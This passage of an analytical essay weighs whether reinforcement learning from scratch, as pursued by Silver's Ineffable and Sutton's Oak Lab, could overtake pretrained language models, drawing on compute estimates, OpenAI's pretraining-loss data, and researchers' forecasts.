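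Greenblatt also expects developers to mix in human data, because a brain-like algorithm would probably reach a useful level sooner with it. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that when Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words would get in the way. But Byrnes accepts that learning to predict what Bob will say is useful, and Greenblatt replies that human data would then help whether we call the process imitation or prediction. A better learning algorithm would make training from scratch more efficient, but if it also worked on recorded human data, it would make pretraining more efficient too, and pretraining might stay ahead.

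One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Foom & Doom 1* suspects that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world much as a transformer does, and that language models instead lack an equivalent of the older brain regions beneath it. In that case, developers might only need to add some parts to a language model. Another comment gives Byrnes some support by explaining why nobody has found the algorithm yet. In 2025, a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps roughly the amount of computation a brain does in a human lifetime, still cost about $200,000, so researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on that scale.

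*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* argues that training a generally capable AI probably takes at least 1,000 times the compute the best consumer GPU can provide, because most known ways of learning from less data use more computation. Byrnes answers that the low estimate rests mainly on how much computation the brain does. He also points out that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, books and games and then learn to drive in 30 hours. That fairly describes what is missing, but not how much compute the missing algorithm would need.

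### Does a child learn from sparse reward?

Even if the brain is as efficient as Byrnes believes, it isn't a clear case of RL from scratch, because much of its learning is prediction. Byrnes counts self-supervised learning among the brain's methods. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira describes Byrnes's brain-like AI as based on actor-critic RL, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates future rewards. Dreamer also combines self-supervised learning with actor-critic RL.

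A child's rewards aren't sparse either. Hunger, pain, curiosity and other people's reactions provide feedback all day, long before the child completes anything as difficult as a school exam. Evolution supplied the rewards, much as OpenAI's engineers gave OpenAI Five points for gaining gold and destroying barracks. Patel reports that Marblestone considers these rewards a more important product of evolution than the brain's other inherited settings. Some, such as curiosity, may be simple enough for a programmer to write down. Nobody knows how much search it would take to find the rest.

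Children also learn from other people. A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, many of them in explanations, and a strict ban on human data would exclude them all. Byrnes's best counterexample is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy. However, they created it together, and later groups of children developed it further. This shows that children can invent a grammar, but not that a child could become generally capable alone.

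A modern adult also uses knowledge that took many lifetimes to discover. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so at 10²⁴ FLOP each, their brains have done around 10³⁵ FLOP. An agent without human data would have to rediscover whatever it needed of that knowledge. It could surely do so with much less compute, since most people spent little of their lives on discovery and many found the same things. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people had learned about Go over centuries, although it had exact rules and a clear winner after every game.

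The brain is good evidence that a learner doesn't need internet text if it has constant prediction, frequent rewards and other people to learn from. Evolution is biology's closest equivalent to an agent that starts with nothing and learns from a rare reward, which for evolution is having offspring that survive. Cotra estimates that evolution took 10¹⁷ times as much computation as a human lifetime.

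## What researchers, investors and forecasters expect

Silver and Sutton want people to design the learning algorithm, and they want the agent to learn everything else from its own experience. They don't plan to repeat evolution. They make their main case in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which rustj describes in *The Shape of the Ask* as a 2025 preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book. Silver repeated the argument in a WIRED interview in April 2026.

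According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that progress driven only by human data is slowing, and that AI systems should collect their own data by acting in the world. They imagine an agent that learns over years rather than in separate conversations. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world instead of a person's opinion of its answers. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and steps.

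### Why human data might set a ceiling

A model that imitated human writing perfectly would know what people know, but not what they haven't discovered yet. Silver and Sutton add that imitation copies ways of thinking as well as facts. A model trained on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago might explain the physical world through spirits, and one trained on the beliefs of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by testing ideas against the world, which a model can't do by reading.

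Human judges can also limit what an agent learns. If a person scores each plan before anyone has tried it, the agent never gets a reward for a good plan that looks bad to the judge. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), Silver cites AlphaGo and AlphaZero as examples of systems that surpassed human ability through RL.

Silver has also compared human data to fossil fuel. The comparison suggests that human data gave AI a quick start but will run out, whereas an agent can always produce more experience by acting. This isn't obviously a reason to avoid pretraining, though, because an agent that starts with human data could still go on to learn from experience, just as the first solar panels worked even though they were made with energy from coal and oil.

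Much of "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is compatible with pretraining on human data. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through RL.

### The mathematics of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 have refuted the strictest form of the ceiling, in which a model pretrained on human text can't discover anything that people don't already know. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, had no known proof for a model to imitate. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that mathematicians at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every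 step. OpenAI's models have also produced a series of important results.

These results also count against a claim by Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs a start-up. Cao told Transformer that a language model is like a net that always has small holes, however densely you weave it. Language models may still miss some ideas, but people had tried for a century and a half to prove the Riemann hypothesis without success.

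Pretraining alone could still have a ceiling. The leading models go through a great deal of RL after pretraining, so their results don't show what pretraining could do without it. A proof checker also provides the kind of feedback that Silver and Sutton want, because its verdict doesn't depend on whether a proof looks promising to a person. The results therefore support their view that learning from experience takes a model beyond human knowledge, but weaken the argument that researchers must abandon human data.

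Mathematics may be an unusually easy case. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas a new theory of ageing might take years of experiments to test. Models trained on human mathematics may also miss whole fields that people never thought of, and solving problems that people posed doesn't rule that out. But if pretrained models have a ceiling in mathematics, it is above what people had managed on some of their hardest problems, which raises the level at which RL from scratch might overtake them.

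### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to test a stricter idea than the one in the chapter. Kahn reports that Silver's company, Ineffable, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs. The hope is that it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them.

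Their main evidence is Go. They write that removing human pretraining raised the Elo rating of DeepMind's program from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But the new program, AlphaGo Zero, also had a better network than the old one. Its 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master, the fairer comparison, corresponds to a difference of only about 360 Elo points.

Huang and Lin say the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", so a lot depends on who builds that world and what they put in it. TechTalks notes that Silver and his co-authors argued in a 2021 paper that a well-designed reward and a complex environment could be enough to produce general intelligence. The designers of the environment would then have to do the hard work, as with XLand. To rediscover language, an agent would presumably need other agents and a reason to talk to them. Rediscovering chemistry would require either a laboratory or a simulator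 that already had the chemistry in it.

Ineffable has hired people who know these difficulties well. Three of its new cofounders, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which did very badly when trained without human games. Oh, who will run RL at the company, is also the first author of the paper on DiscoRL, a learning rule found by automated search. DiscoRL is one of the most relevant published results for Ineffable, but it was developed at DeepMind.

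Ineffable has no product yet, and Transformer doesn't expect one for quite some time. Recent news about the company has concerned money, staff and computers rather than experiments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google. Sovereign AI offers the start-ups it supports, including Ineffable, access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers.

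### Oak Lab

Richard Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. Sutton says current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

The lab's name comes from OaK, which stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a course of action that lasts for many steps, such as walking to the kitchen. Zhong (钟, 2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168, explains that the agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to predict the long-term results of its options. The agent can then plan a trip as a few large steps instead of thousands of muscle movements.

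In the Sequoia podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders set a target of a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. A current data-centre GPU does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 700 watts. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. A trillion-parameter network that uses every parameter needs about 6 × 10¹² FLOP to learn from one step, so it could learn from about five steps a second. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to move the parameters in and out of memory, which would probably exceed the energy used for the computation.

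Over 20 years, such an agent would do about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base. If Oak Lab reached its target and the agent became generally capable in that time, it would have needed far less compute than pretraining does. This compute estimate is close to Byrnes's for brain-like AI, and it depends just as heavily on an algorithm that nobody has yet demonstrated.

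A network that keeps learning also has to avoid forgetting, a problem that Zheng and colleagues suspected in their Craftax agents. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an earlier algorithm that regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units. That algorithm mainly addresses a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things, so the cure has yet to be demonstrated. The reports of Oak Lab's launch describe its goals but no results.

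Sutton and Javed also believe in the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". If they're right, Ineffable has a problem, because its agent will learn in an artificial world that poorly imitates the real one.

But an agent that learns only from the real world can't play thousands of games at once, as OpenAI Five did. Ineffable can use a lot of compute to make up for slow learning, whereas Oak Lab needs an agent that learns from each hour of experience about as well as an animal does. Both companies think intelligence should come from experience, but either could fail for reasons that don't apply to the other.

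### What the money shows

An investor can back RL from scratch while thinking it probably won't overtake pretrained models. Suppose Ineffable would be worth $500 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ignoring later dilution, an investor who bought shares at a $5 billion valuation would break even on average if the chance of success were 1%. Huang and Lin themselves call the bet "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline uncertain.

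Investors have also backed world models, which mostly learn from recordings. According to Transformer, Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs each raised about as much as Ineffable to work on them. The funding shows that investors want a stake in whatever might replace language models, but don't agree on what that will be.

Ineffable's $1.1 billion is enough to pay for a proper test of RL from scratch. At the 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it would buy 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about three times the compute used for Grok 4 and over 20,000 times that used for OpenAI Five. Ineffable can't spend everything on one run, because it has to pay its staff and will need many smaller experiments first. But even a tenth of the money would pay for a run about 2,000 times as large as OpenAI Five's. If such a run stopped improving early, that would be much better evidence against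 RL from scratch than we have now.

### Is pretraining slowing down?

If pretraining had reached its limit, RL from scratch would have time to catch up. Many people believed in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining was close to its limit, and OpenAI's figures partly explain why. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models, measured before any RL, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models hadn't seen.

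The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), except the one for the unreleased model, which comes from the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
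| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The level at which groundbreaking mathematics began | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| The level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased one. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. If the new rate continued, OpenAI could get from 0.732 to the 0.68–0.70 range in two to four months.

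There are several reasons not to extrapolate that far. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI fixed the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. If it is right, improvement will slow once the backlog of research runs out.

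The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 10% higher. The chart could then hide some real progress from 2024 and make the earlier years look too flat. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that the test set is small.

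Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a loss curve showing that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, are still improving at prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working and just got less attention than RL.

Raschka wants to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would be much more useful than a chart of dates for comparing the two routes. If OpenAI got its lower loss by using ten times as much compute, pretraining needs no less compute than before to reach a given level of skill. If the gain came from better methods, RL from scratch has a harder target than it did a year ago.

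### The supply of text

Pretraining could still run short of data. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The largest training sets are already of a similar order of magnitude. Developers can reuse text, but a model learns less with each repetition.

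Improving the text used for pretraining can partly replace adding more of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

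An agent trained from scratch can benefit from improvements in model design but not from improvements in human text. If the two gains multiply, language models became about 44 times as efficient, but less than a tenth of that improvement would have been available to such an agent. Better environments might help it as much as better text helps language models, but nobody seems to have measured how much they have improved training efficiency. Patel and Han's experiments were also small, and the importance of data may differ at the scale of a leading model.

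### More RL, but on pretrained models

The case for learning from experience looks stronger given where recent gains have come from. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from training after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with RL accounting for much of the difference.

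Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that reasoning models have improved about two to three times as fast as other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of short posts, has since pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, Anthropic in late 2025. The post suggests that Anthropic's increase may also have come from RL on reasoning, which would make it a one-off speed-up rather than part of a continuing acceleration.

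In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure how much models that anyone can download have improved without better pretraining. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress didn't need better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

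As this trend continues, developers have less compute to gain by skipping pretraining. For R1-Zero, RL used only about 0.5% as much compute as pretraining, so a developer with the same total budget who skipped pretraining could have done about 200 times as much RL. If RL instead takes nine tenths of the budget, skipping pretraining allows only 11% more RL. A reason to start from random weights would then have to come from the quality of the resulting model.

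Limits on AI development might provide another reason to invest in RL from scratch, even if it took more compute. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain levels of loss, among other measures, until they can understand and monitor their models better. As Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of RL instead. An agent that had never read any code would be terrible at predicting it, so a limit based on loss alone wouldn't restrict that agent.

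### What the forecasts ask

Many well-known researchers doubt that language models are enough, but they were discussing other questions, and their doubts don't imply support for RL from scratch.

*Transformer* quotes LeCun, who spoke before leaving Meta in 2025; Sutskever, who spoke as the head of a new research company; and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who spoke on a 2026 podcast. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a March 2025 report. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), by three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, considers how far developers could get without better pretraining.

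| Date | Who | Forecast or opinion | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AAAI survey | 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI | Whether current methods are enough |
| 2025 | LeCun | "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" | Whether larger language models are enough |
| 2025 | Sutskever | "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers" | Whether progress needs new ideas |
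| 2026 | Hassabis | About 50% that "there's still one or two big ideas left that need to be cracked" | Whether current methods are enough |
| November 2026 | Pachocki | An "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027 | How fast pretraining will improve |
| December 2026 | Larsen and colleagues | "it seems plausible to us that we have good enough pretrains already" | Whether RL and other post-training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers |

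None of these forecasts is about whether RL from scratch will overtake pretrained models. LeCun's preferred design learns first by watching the world, then adds a second system that acts. It would rely heavily on pretraining, though on video rather than mainly on text. Cao wants to combine a language model with explicit symbols and rules. Sutskever, in his remark, calls for research without specifying what it should find.

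The missing ideas Hassabis refers to could also be additions to a pretrained model, such as a better memory or a way to keep learning after release. If we accept the 50% and guess, only for illustration, that there is a one-in-ten chance that the missing idea involves dropping human data, the chance that RL from scratch is the answer is 5%. Any guess short of certainty would put that chance below 50%.

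The AAAI survey is also dated, because respondents answered before most of the large gains from RL on reasoning and well before the 2026 results in mathematics. Its phrase "scaling up current approaches" is vague, since pretraining followed by RL was already a current approach in early 2025. Someone who answered "unlikely" might have been thinking of pretraining alone.

Sutton comes closer to a direct prediction. He says on Sequoia's podcast that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That could mean that the other three quarters will make pretraining unnecessary, or that someone could add them to a pretrained model. Sutton clearly prefers the first reading. Huang and Lin share Silver's optimism but give neither a probability nor a date. Silver has written that generative language and code are "in good hands", and he doesn't seem to expect them to fail.

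Other forecasts are about timing. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to start in 2027. Transformer considers it increasingly likely that language models will pass a threshold of general intelligence before any rival overtakes them. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), by a Google DeepMind researcher, lists a change of technological paradigm as one of four routes beyond that threshold, along with larger models, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. On that view, a new method might matter most after pretrained models have become generally capable.

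A useful forecasting question would have to specify the compute, the date and the tasks. One example is whether, by the end of 2030, an agent trained without human data will match the best pretrained model of 2026 across a broad set of practical tasks, using no more training compute than that model did. Forecasters would also have to agree on how to test an agent that had developed its own language instead of learning ours.

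### When AI systems do the research

AI systems, rather than people, may find a better RL algorithm. Huxiu reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also contributed to the company's work on pretraining. DiscoRL has already shown that an automated search can find a learning rule that beats the ones people designed.

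If a simple and efficient learning algorithm exists, as Byrnes believes, thousands of AI models working as researchers would be more likely to find it than the few people looking for it now. They could test ideas in fast environments like Craftax. An agent that used the algorithm would still count as starting from scratch even though the models that invented it were pretrained on internet text, just as AlphaGo Zero counts even though humans designed it.

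But AI researchers can improve pretraining too, and they may find it easier because they can learn sooner whether an idea worked. A change to a pretraining recipe affects the loss in a small run, and developers have years of practice in predicting what will happen in a larger one. In RL with rare rewards, most small runs score zero, so a good idea and a bad one can look the same. Bansal and colleagues also found that two runs with the same settings can end very differently.

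The companies whose AI systems are best at research earn their money from pretrained models, and will probably use those systems mostly to improve pretrained models. Ineffable and Oak Lab can rent similar systems to help with their own work, but they have less money for experiments. A better learning algorithm might help both pretrained models and reinforcement learning from scratch, as Greenblatt argued.

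Automated research makes it more likely that someone eventually finds an efficient way to train from scratch, but less likely that an agent trained that way reaches general capability first. An AI system that can invent a fundamentally new way of learning already has much of the general capability that RL from scratch is meant to produce, and the AI systems that do research today are all pretrained.
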